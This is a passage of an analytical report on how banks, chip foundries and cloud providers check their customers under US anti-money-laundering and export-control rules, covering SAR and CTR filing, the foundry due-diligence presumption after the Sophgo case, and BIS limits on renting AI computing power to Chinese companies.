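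Monitoring gives the bank its first evidence about Northgate that doesn't come from the company's own paperwork. Software checks each transaction against fixed rules and the customer's history. Suppose that in the fifth month the company deposits $9,400 in cash on Monday, $9,200 on Wednesday and $9,600 on Friday, at three branches, and the next week sends $27,000 to an electronics trader in Hong Kong. The software might raise one alert for cash deposits just under $10,000 and another for a payment that doesn't fit a tile business.

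The $10,000 reporting threshold applies to a customer's total cash in a single day. The three deposits would have triggered a currency transaction report (CTR) if they had been made on the same day. Deliberately splitting deposits to avoid the report is a crime even if the money was legally obtained.

Filing a CTR requires no judgment, and banks and other businesses sent FinCEN 21.5 million of them in fiscal 2025. RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024) describes a GAO finding that law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to look at about 5.4% of the CTRs filed from 2014 to 2023. Treasury set the reporting threshold in 1972. GAO calculated that adjusting it for inflation would have raised it to about $72,880 in 2023 and cut the number of reports filed each year by at least 90%.

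The IRS's criminal investigators object to that idea. Nearly half of the investigations they opened in fiscal 2025 had a main subject with a CTR under $20,000, according to IRS (2026), and the median amounts on the reports they used were around $12,000. A threshold of $72,880 would have eliminated almost all of those reports. FinCEN has instead lowered the threshold in parts of Texas and New Mexico, where money-transfer shops and similar businesses must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more until March 2027.

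### From alert to report

An analyst at the bank now opens Northgate's alerts. She can read the application, the account history and earlier alerts, and look up the company online. She can't see the Hong Kong trader's books or where the cash came from. She also can't see Northgate's accounts at other banks, unless those banks share what they know under a voluntary scheme.

There may be an innocent explanation. Northgate may have held a clearance sale for small builders who pay in cash, and the Hong Kong company may collect payments for a tile factory in the same group. The analyst can ask the customer. Banks have often avoided such conversations because telling a customer about a SAR is illegal. In September 2026 FinCEN and the banking regulators reminded them that the secrecy covers the report and anything that would reveal it, but not the underlying transactions. A bank may ask about the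 source of funds or the purpose of a payment, as Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) explains. The bank is again relying on what the customer tells it, though an invoice is harder to fake than an explanation.

Most alerts do not lead to a suspicious activity report (SAR). In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, 19 institutions reported reviewing about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filing about 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. The survey is old and covers mainly big banks, and the institute wanted lighter rules. Even so, the ratio is about what one would expect when honest customers vastly outnumber launderers.

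An analyst who closes an alert rarely finds out whether the customer was a criminal, so the bank doesn't know how many launderers it let go. We therefore can't conclude that 24 of every 25 alerts were wrong.

If the analyst still finds the activity suspicious, the bank must decide whether to file a report. It must file on transactions of $5,000 or more when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime or that the customer is evading the reporting rules. It generally has 30 days after detecting the facts, or 60 if it has no suspect. The analyst describes in the report what happened and why it looks odd. The bank may then keep the account or close it.

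Northgate's $27,000 reached Hong Kong weeks before anyone at FinCEN could read about the payment. A suspicious activity report (SAR) supports a later investigation but was never a good way to stop a payment.

### How many reports, and at what cost

FinCEN counted 4.3 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in fiscal 2022, 4.6 million in 2023, 4.7 million in 2024 and 4.8 million, or about 13,000 a day, in 2025. Banks, savings associations and credit unions filed 2.193 million SARs in calendar 2025, a little over half of the 4.1 million from all filers, according to *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), a summary of FinCEN data by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars. That total is well below FinCEN's 4.8 million for fiscal 2025. The three-month difference between the two years can hardly explain the gap, so the totals probably count different sets of filings.

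Costs are harder to measure. The 19 institutions in the Bank Policy Institute survey reported spending about $2.4 billion and employing 14,000 people on compliance in 2017. That is roughly $3,750 for each SAR they filed, but the money also paid for identity checks, CTRs and sanctions screening. In 2020 GAO estimated that direct costs at 11 banks ranged from about 0.4% to 2.4% of operating expenses in 2018 and were proportionally higher for small banks. The largest estimate, $61 billion for all financial institutions in the United States and Canada, comes from a 2024 study by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products and so has the most to gain from a high figure.

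GAO's estimates are the most useful for judging a bank's incentives because GAO sells nothing to banks and does not represent them. Compliance costs of 1% or 2% of expenses won't bankrupt a bank, but the compliance cost of an account like Northgate's may still exceed what the bank earns from it.

### Defensive filing

Defensive filing means reporting a customer mainly to protect the bank from later criticism. In Takáts's model, it causes the very large number of reports.

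Northgate's analyst may think the clearance sale is the likelier story. If she closes the alert and Northgate turns out to be a front, an examiner or prosecutor will have a file showing that the bank saw the deposits and did nothing. But if she files and Northgate is innocent, the company will never learn of the report, and federal law protects the bank from a lawsuit over it. Closing an alert properly can also take nearly as much writing as a SAR. In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators told banks that they do not have to document a decision not to file, and that deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves require a SAR. The guidance makes closing an alert less work, but it does not help an analyst who closes the wrong one.

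The penalties are rare and large. In fiscal 2025 FinCEN issued three civil penalties, totalling over $1.3 billion, nearly all of it against TD Bank. A compliance officer who sees one bank in thousands pay that much will probably think more about avoiding a similar penalty than about what happens to the average bank.

Nobody can count defensive reports directly, because they look like any other suspicious activity report (SAR) and the form doesn't record the bank's motive. The growth in filings is weak evidence, since it could plausibly reflect either nervous banks or more fraud. A better clue would be how often law enforcement follows up. In the Bank Policy Institute survey, the institutions that kept records reported follow-up questions from law enforcement on a median of 4% of their SARs. This understates how many SARs are useful, because an agent who finds everything she needs in a report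 has no reason to call the bank.

Banks also file broadly because they seldom hear which reports helped. Representatives of financial institutions interviewed for GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) asked for more updates on priority threats and more tips on writing useful SARs. The IRS's criminal investigators began a programme in March 2025 to give banks feedback on their reports. Examiners can tell a bank that it filed too few reports, but without feedback the bank has little way to learn that it filed too many.

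### Who reads the reports

Northgate's SAR goes into a FinCEN database that 464 federal, state and local agencies can search with FinCEN's own tool. Their staff ran about 2.5 million searches that way in fiscal 2025. Agencies that have connected the data to their own systems ran another 61.4 million. These figures don't show what share of SARs a person ever read, because a search can return no reports, or many that no one opens.

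Teams of investigators also meet regularly in all 94 federal judicial districts to look through new filings and assign leads. A SAR on $28,200 in cash will be one of thousands there. It is more likely to matter if somebody is already investigating Dana Cole, or if three other banks have reported payments to the same Hong Kong trader.

FinCEN can see such overlaps when no single bank can. In September 2026 it combined 33,904 reports to identify about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity linked to overseas investment-scam centres. Investigators had reviewed 16,172 reports, more than 400 per case, in the 37 prosecutions that agencies nominated for FinCEN's annual awards. These are showcase examples, but they suggest that reports are most useful in bulk.

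FBI figures give a rough idea of how many SARs relate to active investigations. In fiscal 2025, 20,132 SARs named a subject of an FBI investigation in the five programmes that FinCEN lists, which include complex financial crime and drug trafficking. That is about 0.4% of all SARs filed. The share that proves useful is higher, because other agencies also use SARs and a report may become useful years later. Usefulness also varies by type of crime. The FBI linked SARs or CTRs to 47.6% of active investigations in its drug programme and 15.1% in international terrorism.

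Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, investigators with credible evidence against a person or company can also ask banks, through FinCEN, whether the suspect has an account. In fiscal 2025 they made 1,065 requests about 6,883 people and companies and got 64,259 positive responses, an average of more than nine per subject. Because the government has already identified the suspect, the bank only has to search its own records. This avoids nearly all the guesswork in a SAR, but it doesn't help find criminals whom nobody suspects yet.

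### Does the system work?

The harshest verdict comes from the researcher Ronald Pol, who asked in the title of a 2020 article whether anti-money-laundering is the world's least effective policy experiment. He estimated that the policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that compliance costs are more than a hundred times the criminal funds recovered. The figure for criminal finances is necessarily a guess, because criminals hide their income. But even if they earned only a tenth of what he assumed, the share affected would still be below 1%.

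Defenders reply that recovered money is the wrong measure because it misses the crimes people never commit, knowing they couldn't safely spend the proceeds. They add that others launder anyway but pay more for it. FinCEN warned in August 2025 that Mexican cartels use Chinese money-laundering networks, which they would hardly need if they could deposit the cash themselves. This argument is reasonable but hard to test. The shell-company experiments suggest that one barrier to laundering was easy to get past, at least in 2012.

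The second reply is that SARs help investigators catch people. The IRS's criminal investigators searched the reports in 94% of their cases in fiscal 2025. Over the three years to 2025, almost 89% of the investigations they recommended for prosecution had a main subject with at least one filing, and those cases had a 98% conviction rate. In fiscal 2025, the FBI arrested 5,957 people with ties to the reports.

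These numbers show that investigators use the database heavily, but not what would have happened without it. In two-thirds of the investigations the IRS opened, the main subject had a CTR, which is unsurprising because these subjects often run businesses that take cash. Federal prosecutors win most of the cases they bring, with or without a SAR. Investigators could also subpoena some of what they get from banks, such as account records and copies of passports, if banks kept records but never filed reports.

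The IRS also publishes the share of its investigations that began with a filing, which comes closer to measuring what the reports add. That share was 11.7% in fiscal 2025. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that wants less financial reporting, cites the figure as a sign of failure and notes that it has fallen for four years in a row. Cato wrongly attributes the whole 11.7% to SARs, which account for about nine-tenths of it. Roughly one investigation in ten started with a SAR and one in a hundred with a CTR. The SAR share would be respectable for a tip line, but it is small for a system that produces 4.8 million SARs a year.

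Money is recovered more readily when a victim reports the crime. FinCEN runs a programme that helps victims of online fraud, such as companies tricked into paying false invoices, freeze transfers abroad. Victims reported about $363 million to it in fiscal 2025. Foreign partners froze half of that and returned $95.5 million. The comparison with laundering is unfair in one respect, because a fraud victim knows that a crime has happened and wants the money back, while Northgate's bank has no such complainant.

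Better evidence would settle some of this, and the government has been slow to collect it. FinCEN's own survey for fiscal 2025 found that 91% of about 1,400 users considered the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime. FinCEN concedes that a low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness, and GAO found that 2% to 10% of those asked answered the surveys from 2018 to 2022. GAO also found that no agency tracks the results of money-laundering investigations across the government, and it asked the Justice Department to develop a way to do so. The department gave the work to its organized-crime drug task forces, which had started to build a shared database, but it closed the task forces in July 2025.

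## Presuming that a chip is restricted: foundries

Unlike a bank, which can watch an account for years and report the customer later if something looks wrong, a foundry has to judge an order before it ships, because it can't follow a chip afterwards or get it back. Until 2025, foundries could largely take the customer's word for what the chip was.

### What the foundry can measure

A chip designer sends the foundry a design file that describes the circuit layer by layer. The foundry prints the circuit many times on a silicon disc called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. The foundry or a separate packaging company then mounts one or more dies in a case, called a package, that connects them to a circuit board. An AI processor's package usually also holds high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds the processor data very quickly.

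US export rules restrict chips mainly by their computing performance. The main measure, total processing performance (TPP), is roughly the number of calculations a chip can do per second, adjusted for their precision. A foundry can make a chip without knowing its TPP. It knows the manufacturing process and the area of each die, so it can estimate how many transistors the die contains, but it has mostly relied on the designer's statement of the chip's performance.

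A foundry that has a chip's design file may still be unable to tell whether the chip is restricted. As BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains, the foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse the file, and it is hard to work out a chip's performance from the file. If an outside packager combines the die with others, the foundry may not know what the finished chip can do.

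In 2023 BIS told foundries to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign. A foundry that saw one had to ask about the end use and the buyer before going ahead. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors, which the warning sign did not cover, could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could also keep each die just under 50 billion transistors and have a packager combine several.

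### Sophgo's order

The United States has kept Huawei under a strict export ban since 2020. In 2023 and 2024 TSMC nonetheless made dies, ordered by another company, that ended up in Huawei's processors. In an August 2026 letter to BIS, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered the dies as if they were for its own products and then diverted them to Huawei.

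In October 2024 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, found a die made by TSMC in one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and has since cut ties with other companies over similar concerns. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Sophgo on its Entity List, the Taipei Times reported. Exporters need a licence to send US goods or technology to anyone on that list.

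Moolenaar cites estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that the dies numbered in the millions and the wafers were worth roughly $500 million. TSMC faces a possible penalty of $1 billion, which the government had still not imposed when Moolenaar wrote, almost two years after the discovery.

A $1 billion penalty would be twice the estimated value of the wafers, but it may not deter a foundry that is unlikely to pay it. Suppose a foundry makes a $250 million profit on a $500 million order. Even if it knew that the customer was diverting the chips, the expected penalty would exceed its profit only if the chance of paying were above one in four. Moolenaar does not accuse TSMC of knowing about any diversion. TSMC also risks more than a fine, since it has told shareholders that a breach could halt production.

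### Reversing the burden of proof

In January 2025 BIS told foundries and packagers to presume that certain logic chips they want to export are restricted data-centre processors, and to get a licence if the rules require one for that type of chip. The rule covers logic chips, which process data rather than store it, made at the "16/14 nanometre" generation or a more advanced one. A foundry or packager can overcome the presumption only if the designer has a recognized status or a trusted company attests to the chip's transistor count.

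The table gives the original conditions. "Embargoed country" here means Macau or any country under a US arms embargo, including China.

| Who vouches for the chip | Conditions in January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Approved designer | US agencies have vetted the company and put it on a public list, which began with 33 names |
| Authorized designer | The company has its headquarters in Taiwan or a country in certain groups that cooperate on export controls, has no ultimate parent in an embargoed country, and gives the foundry information to pass on to BIS |
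| The foundry | It packages the chip itself, outside the embargoed countries, and attests that the transistor count is under the limit |
| Approved packager | One of 24 listed companies packages the chip and attests that the transistor count is under the limit |

The limit is 30 billion transistors in the finished package. If the package has no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for chips exported in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029.

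The foundry calculates a die's transistor count by multiplying its area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. If a process can fit 100 million, a die of 280 square millimetres counts as 28 billion transistors, just under the limit, and a package with two such dies counts as 56 billion. Because the formula uses the density the process allows, it tends to overstate the count for chips with less tightly packed circuits.

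BIS chose these properties because a foundry can check them. The foundry already knows which process it used, and it can confirm the number of dies with the packager. Under a knowledge standard, a foundry could benefit from knowing little, but now it has to treat the chip as restricted unless it has evidence that it isn't.

The rule would probably have stopped the scheme that Moolenaar describes. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have become an approved or authorized designer. It could have relied on a transistor count only if TSMC or an approved packager had packaged the chips, but Huawei needed bare dies to build into its own processors.

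Transistor count is only a proxy for performance. BIS considers it very unlikely that a package under the limit is an advanced AI chip, but many chips over the limit have nothing to do with AI. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, co-written by a former TSMC lawyer and published by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that the foundry rule reaches well beyond AI chips. A harmless chip can also be presumed restricted because the exporter can't get an acceptable attestation.

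The approved packagers are like the employers in the Danish tax study, because they report what they know from their own work and are not the party whose honesty is in doubt. But the designer may be paying the packager, which gives the packager some of the auditor's conflict of interest. Its main reason to be truthful is that BIS can take it off the list.

### What foundries must report

For an authorized designer, the foundry has to do much of the vetting. Its reports must include a know-your-customer form covering whether the designer is a genuine business, whether anyone in the deal appears on US screening lists, whether a freight company is named as the final destination, and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. If an answer raises a concern that the foundry can't resolve, it must investigate further before it ships.

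Every quarter, the foundry sends BIS the form and a list of the restricted or presumed-restricted chips it sold to each authorized designer, with product names and quantities. BIS gave this duty to foundries because only a few of them can make such chips, and those few serve many designers.

The quantities may be the most useful part of the report. A small company that orders hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of wafers for a product with few buyers should attract attention, and BIS can compare its orders across foundries. The form is weaker evidence because much of it relies on what the designer discloses. A front company in Taiwan with a hidden Chinese owner could answer every question plausibly, just as the imaginary Northgate Tile could name a cousin as its owner.

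### Was the rule still in force?

The foundry rule determines which chips a foundry must presume to be restricted, but other rules determine where a restricted chip may go without a licence. In the same week of January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send such chips anywhere in the world, with some exceptions. On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce that rule (GAO, *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*, 2026).

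That left a gap, because a foundry could presume that a die was restricted and still argue that it needed no licence to send the die to an unapproved designer in, for example, Malaysia.

BIS partly closed the gap on May 31, 2026. It confirmed that a 2023 licence requirement still covered companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country, wherever they operate, according to Wise's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The requirement therefore applied to a Chinese company's openly owned subsidiary in Singapore, but it was less clear how it would catch a front company that appeared to have no Chinese parent.

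Moolenaar warned in his August letter that foundries might read the abandonment of the AI Diffusion Rule as ending the foundry rule too, which could lead to another case like Sophgo's. He asked BIS either to issue guidance that the worldwide licence requirement still applied to foundries, or to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule formally and write a separate requirement for them. He also wrote that, to the committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed the foundry rule all along. The letter is therefore evidence of a legal weakness, but not that any chips were lost because of it.

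### The November 2026 changes

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on November 19, formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement. It added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The rule also limits the computing power that foreign data centres may supply to Chinese companies.

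BIS also made the foundry presumption harder to overcome. The Korean journalist 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reports that some designers can no longer rely on a transistor count attested by the foundry or an approved packager. The change affects designers that are located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in one of the five countries or in a country that the US already treats as a security concern. These designers can overcome the presumption only if they are approved or authorized.

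The change targets Chinese-backed companies in Southeast Asia that divide a design into chips below the transistor limit and have them made in South Korea or Taiwan. Because the original limit applies to each package, a buyer could have ordered many packages of 28 billion transistors and used them together. A lower limit would have made this less attractive, but it would also have covered more of other companies' ordinary chips.

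Chinese designers lose the most. They could not become approved or authorized themselves, so CSIS had advised them to hire approved packagers outside China. With that route closed, they apparently need a licence even for a small chip that would be useless for training AI. By contrast, a designer in Singapore can still apply for approval.

Designers in countries that BIS hasn't named can still use a transistor count, so an evader has a reason to set up its next front company in one of them. BIS can name more countries, and it has threatened those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export controls. It is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

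### Designers who are not on the list

The first list of approved designers included Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm, along with Boeing, Tesla and the payments company Block. A company can apply if it has designed chips or has credible plans to do so. But BIS and the other agencies reviewing applications also consider how long the applicant has been buying advanced chips and how well it has complied with export rules. A start-up working on its first chip has little record of either. Rejected companies may reapply and may still seek licences.

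So far, most designers outside the embargoed countries, such as a British start-up, have been able to count as authorized without applying to BIS, as long as they give the foundry the required information. BIS had planned to end this arrangement on April 13, 2026, but its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31, partly to give the agency more time to process applications. BIS estimated that the extension would lead to about 20 more approved designers.

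After December 31, a designer that BIS hasn't approved will be authorized only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days from its application. One that applies on December 31 will lose its authorization on June 29, 2027 if BIS hasn't approved it by then, even if the delay is entirely the agency's fault. If its chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, it may still be able to rely on the transistor count. A start-up trying to compete with Nvidia, which is already approved, probably can't, because its chips will have too many transistors. The burden is therefore heaviest on new designers of large AI chips.

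BIS estimated that the January 2025 rule would lead to 375 more licence applications a year and 1,704 other submissions, which would take 385 hours in total. That is less than 14 minutes per submission, enough time to fill in a form but not to investigate a customer. BIS did not analyse the rule's effect on small businesses, and did not have to, because the law exempted the rule from the usual notice and comment.

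The larger harm to small designers may come from the foundries, which have the usual reason to drop customers who bring in little revenue. CSIS cites reports that TSMC stopped shipping orders packaged in Chinese facilities, even when an approved packager handled them. If those reports are right, TSMC was more cautious than the rule required. A foundry that can fill its factories with orders from approved designers has little reason to risk accepting an unknown one.

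Still, the presumption seems worth keeping. BIS says designers in Taiwan and the cooperating countries account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue, and nearly all of them can proceed without a licence until the end of 2026. Meanwhile, the Sophgo order alone may have given Huawei millions of dies. The 180-day limit is harder to defend. BIS could let authorized status last until it decides on the application, with quarterly reports continuing in the meantime. This would give dishonest applicants some extra time, but it would keep honest ones from losing their foundry because of a backlog at BIS.

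None of these checks follows a chip after an approved designer has sold it, so smugglers can still divert finished processors.

### Tracing the owners

An exporter can check a buyer's name against the Entity List in seconds, but a listed company can try to avoid this check by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025, BIS extended the list's restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed ones (Paul, Weiss, *New Commerce Rule Applies Entity List and Other Restrictions*, 2025).

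This affiliates rule took effect on September 29, 2025, but BIS suspended it for a year starting November 10. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through January 10, 2027.

If the rule returns, exporters will have to find out who owns their customers, a problem banks already face with beneficial owners. Exporters may have less information than banks, because the customer is often abroad, in a country where company ownership isn't public. The threshold also encourages restructuring, since a listed company that cuts its stake in a customer from 51% to 49% would no longer meet the ownership test.

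Checking who owns a customer may not help in a case like Sophgo's. Moolenaar calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei but does not allege that Huawei owned any of it. A front company can work for someone else under a contract or private understanding that doesn't appear in a share register.

Even without the affiliates rule, BIS's new data-centre restrictions require foreign foundries to investigate whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

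## Limiting the computing power a customer may rent: cloud providers

Unlike a foundry, a cloud provider can cut a customer off at any time, so it can act on what it learns after the rental begins. But it may learn very little about what the customer is doing.

Suppose a Singapore company called Harbour Vision asks a cloud provider in Malaysia to rent it 1,000 Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI processors, for one year. It says it will train software that analyzes camera footage from container ports. That may be true, or a Chinese AI laboratory that cannot buy the chips may have set up Harbour Vision to rent them.

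### What the provider can see

The provider assigned the 1,000 chips, so it knows how they are connected and how many hours each one runs. It can meter the servers' power use and the data moving in and out, and it can usually log the internet addresses that users connect from. It already collects most of this information to bill accurately and keep the building running.

The provider normally knows only what the customer says the computing power is for, because large customers often rent whole servers and install their own software, and the provider has no password. On smaller, shared services, the provider could in principle read the customer's code and data, but it usually promises not to. If Harbour Vision rents some of its chips to other companies, the provider's records still list only Harbour Vision as the customer.

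Several firms may share the provider's job. One company may own the building and its power supply. A neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips, may fill the building with servers, and a reseller may rent a block of those servers and resell it in smaller pieces. The building's owner is furthest from the final user and may have little information beyond a lease and an electricity meter. The meter is still useful, because a tenant can't hide heavy electricity use. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so Harbour Vision's order needs about 1.3 megawatts before cooling.

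### Renting was not exporting

US export law long gave cloud providers no reason to check their customers. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS similarly allowed foreigners to use a program on a US server as long as they could not download it and received no code or licence key.

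This mattered little while almost anybody could buy the chips. After the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Chinese companies could not buy H100s but could still legally rent thousands of them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, large cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and Chinese customers had reserved much of the capacity under contracts of five to seven years. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities had sought restricted US technology through cloud services in other countries, which was also legal.

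Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that renting even a modest share of US cloud capacity could be raising China's AI computing power by more than 60%. King projected that China would own less than 5% as much computing power as the United States in 2026, so renting roughly 3% of the American total would be enough for an increase of that size.

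### The proposal to identify foreign customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made US cloud providers check their customers much more like banks do. It was based on an order Donald Trump signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers, and an order on AI that Joe Biden signed in October 2023. Providers would have had to verify the identity of each foreign customer, collect details including its address, source of payment and IP addresses, and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. A provider with a good enough programme to prevent abuse could have asked for an exemption from the identity checks.

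Providers would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer used their servers to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Biden's order had set an interim threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, more than any known training run had used at the time. A provider can calculate how many operations its chips could have performed, but would have had to infer whether they belonged to one training run or many unrelated jobs.

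Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the rule, and this removed the basis for the AI reports. The 2021 order could still have supported the identity checks, but in May 2026 King described access to computing power through the cloud as still unrestricted.

### Asking a Chinese buyer to check its users

The next KYC duty applied to chip buyers in China. A US rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15 allows sales there of some advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200, if BIS grants a licence. The buyer must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely. The exporter must also give BIS a list of remote users who are located in China or seven other countries, including Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parent is located in one of them. An independent laboratory must test every shipment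 before it leaves the United States.

The laboratory's evidence is good because the laboratory examines the chip itself and is not the party under suspicion. The evidence about users is much weaker. A Chinese cloud company has to refuse service to its own country's armed forces at the request of a foreign government. It faces the same limits as any other provider on what it can learn about its customers, and its own government can order it to cooperate. The American exporter can do little more than pass on the list it receives. BIS can refuse the buyer's next licence, but only if it finds out about the breach.

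In early 2026, people in industry, the administration and Congress were arguing over whether the controls were too weak or so strict that nobody could sell, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). Both complaints could be right, because a conscientious buyer may decide that it cannot make the promise while a careless one signs it.

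The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes limits on remote access as a shift from blocking individual shipments to managing how much computing power someone accumulates and uses over time. That description fits the rule BIS issued in November even better.

### What the November rule regulates

The rule of November 19, 2026 puts a condition on the chip instead of simply declaring that renting out a server is an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that it will go into a data centre that supplies Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The rule covers data centres anywhere outside the United States, but not those inside it, because a chip that stays in the country is not exported. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent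 is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Wiley concludes that the rule materially narrows BIS's old position on the cloud without entirely overturning it.

The condition still applies after the chips are sold. If a provider buys chips for local customers and later wants to rent a Chinese customer more computing power than the limit allows, it needs a licence for that too. Morrison Foerster notes that this requirement binds whoever holds the chips, even a company that had no part in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the condition.

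BIS therefore expects both the Malaysian provider and the company that sells the provider its chips to investigate Harbour Vision, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls it, even though the chip seller has never dealt with Harbour Vision.

US export regulations define knowledge to include an awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a firm's wilful avoidance of the facts. A provider that asks sensible questions and receives convincing lies has probably complied, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides afterwards which questions were sensible. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, so BIS officials will also be interpreting a text that others wrote.

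Providers that already supplied Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they must stop or "face future export restrictions". In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had told genuine data-centre operators that, until further notice, they did not have to stop using their chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of the new rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable. But a provider that wins that argument will still need chips next year, and the US can threaten to cut off companies that its courts may not be able to fine.

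### The limit in chips

The limit is 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the sum of the TPP of every chip supplied. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on to adjust for precision. According to Nvidia's published specifications, an H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

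990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per H100

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, or 40,000 in its fastest version, so the limit equals 300 to 333 B200s, depending on the version. Harbour Vision's 1,000 H100s exceed the limit by about a third.

Because TPP measures speed rather than total work, a customer who rents 800 H100s for a week is over the limit, while one who rents 700 for five years is under it. A customer just at the limit whose chips averaged 40% of their top speed would need more than ten years to complete the 10<sup>26</sup> operations in Biden's order. The November rule therefore reaches much smaller customers than the 2024 reporting duty would have. That makes sense because BIS wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them. But unless BIS raises the limit, customers will be able to rent fewer chips of each faster generation.

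The rule counts "linked data centres" together, so a provider can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips between two connected buildings. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Big cloud companies routinely connect their sites, so the firm suggests that they consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

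It is less clear whether each Chinese customer has its own limit or all those in a building share one. BIS's summary refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's refers to "companies". If the limits are separate, ten unrelated Chinese tenants could each use 700 H100s in one building without a licence, but if they share a limit, the second tenant would exceed it. Providers can ask BIS to clarify this during the comment period.

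### Which parts a provider can check

A provider's records are much better on some of the rule's tests than on others.

| The rule asks | What the provider can find out | How a customer could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing power does the customer get? | The number of chips assigned, checked against the power meter | Rent less than the limit from several unconnected providers |
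| Where is its headquarters? | Registration papers, address, staff | Set up a company in another country |
| Who is its ultimate parent? | Declared owners, and a public register if there is one | Use a nominee, or a contract instead of shares |
| Does anyone else get access through it? | The customer's promise, or its own list of customers | Leave the real user off the list |
| Is the work a commercial recommender system? | The customer's description of the work | Describe other work as recommendation |

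A cloud provider can easily report how much computing power a customer rents, because it assigns the chips and charges for them. It is reporting its own conduct, much as an employer reports the wages it pays.

The parent test works well on companies that don't hide their ownership. It would catch ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, whether it rented under its own name or through an openly owned Singapore subsidiary. Because renting was legal, companies like this had little reason to conceal who they were, and the long contracts that the Carnegie Endowment describes were not secret. The rule should therefore catch a great deal of computing power at first, but it also gives these companies a reason to hide. Harbour Vision would be harder to catch because, as with a foundry's customers, a private contract can take the place of shares, and the company may have no Chinese parent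 at all. The ban on supplying computing power "for" a Chinese company would still cover that arrangement, but it gives the provider no way to detect it.

The provider is least able to check what a customer uses the chips for. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which video or product a person sees next, because BIS thinks they do not pose the same threat. But recommender systems are AI models too, and companies train and run them on the same chips as chatbots. A company that builds both, as ByteDance does, could rent 5,000 chips for video recommendations without a licence and use some of them at night to train a language model, and neither the number of chips nor the name on the account would change. Patterns in power use and network traffic might give the provider a clue, but the rule does not rely on any tested method of interpreting them.

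### The case for making providers check

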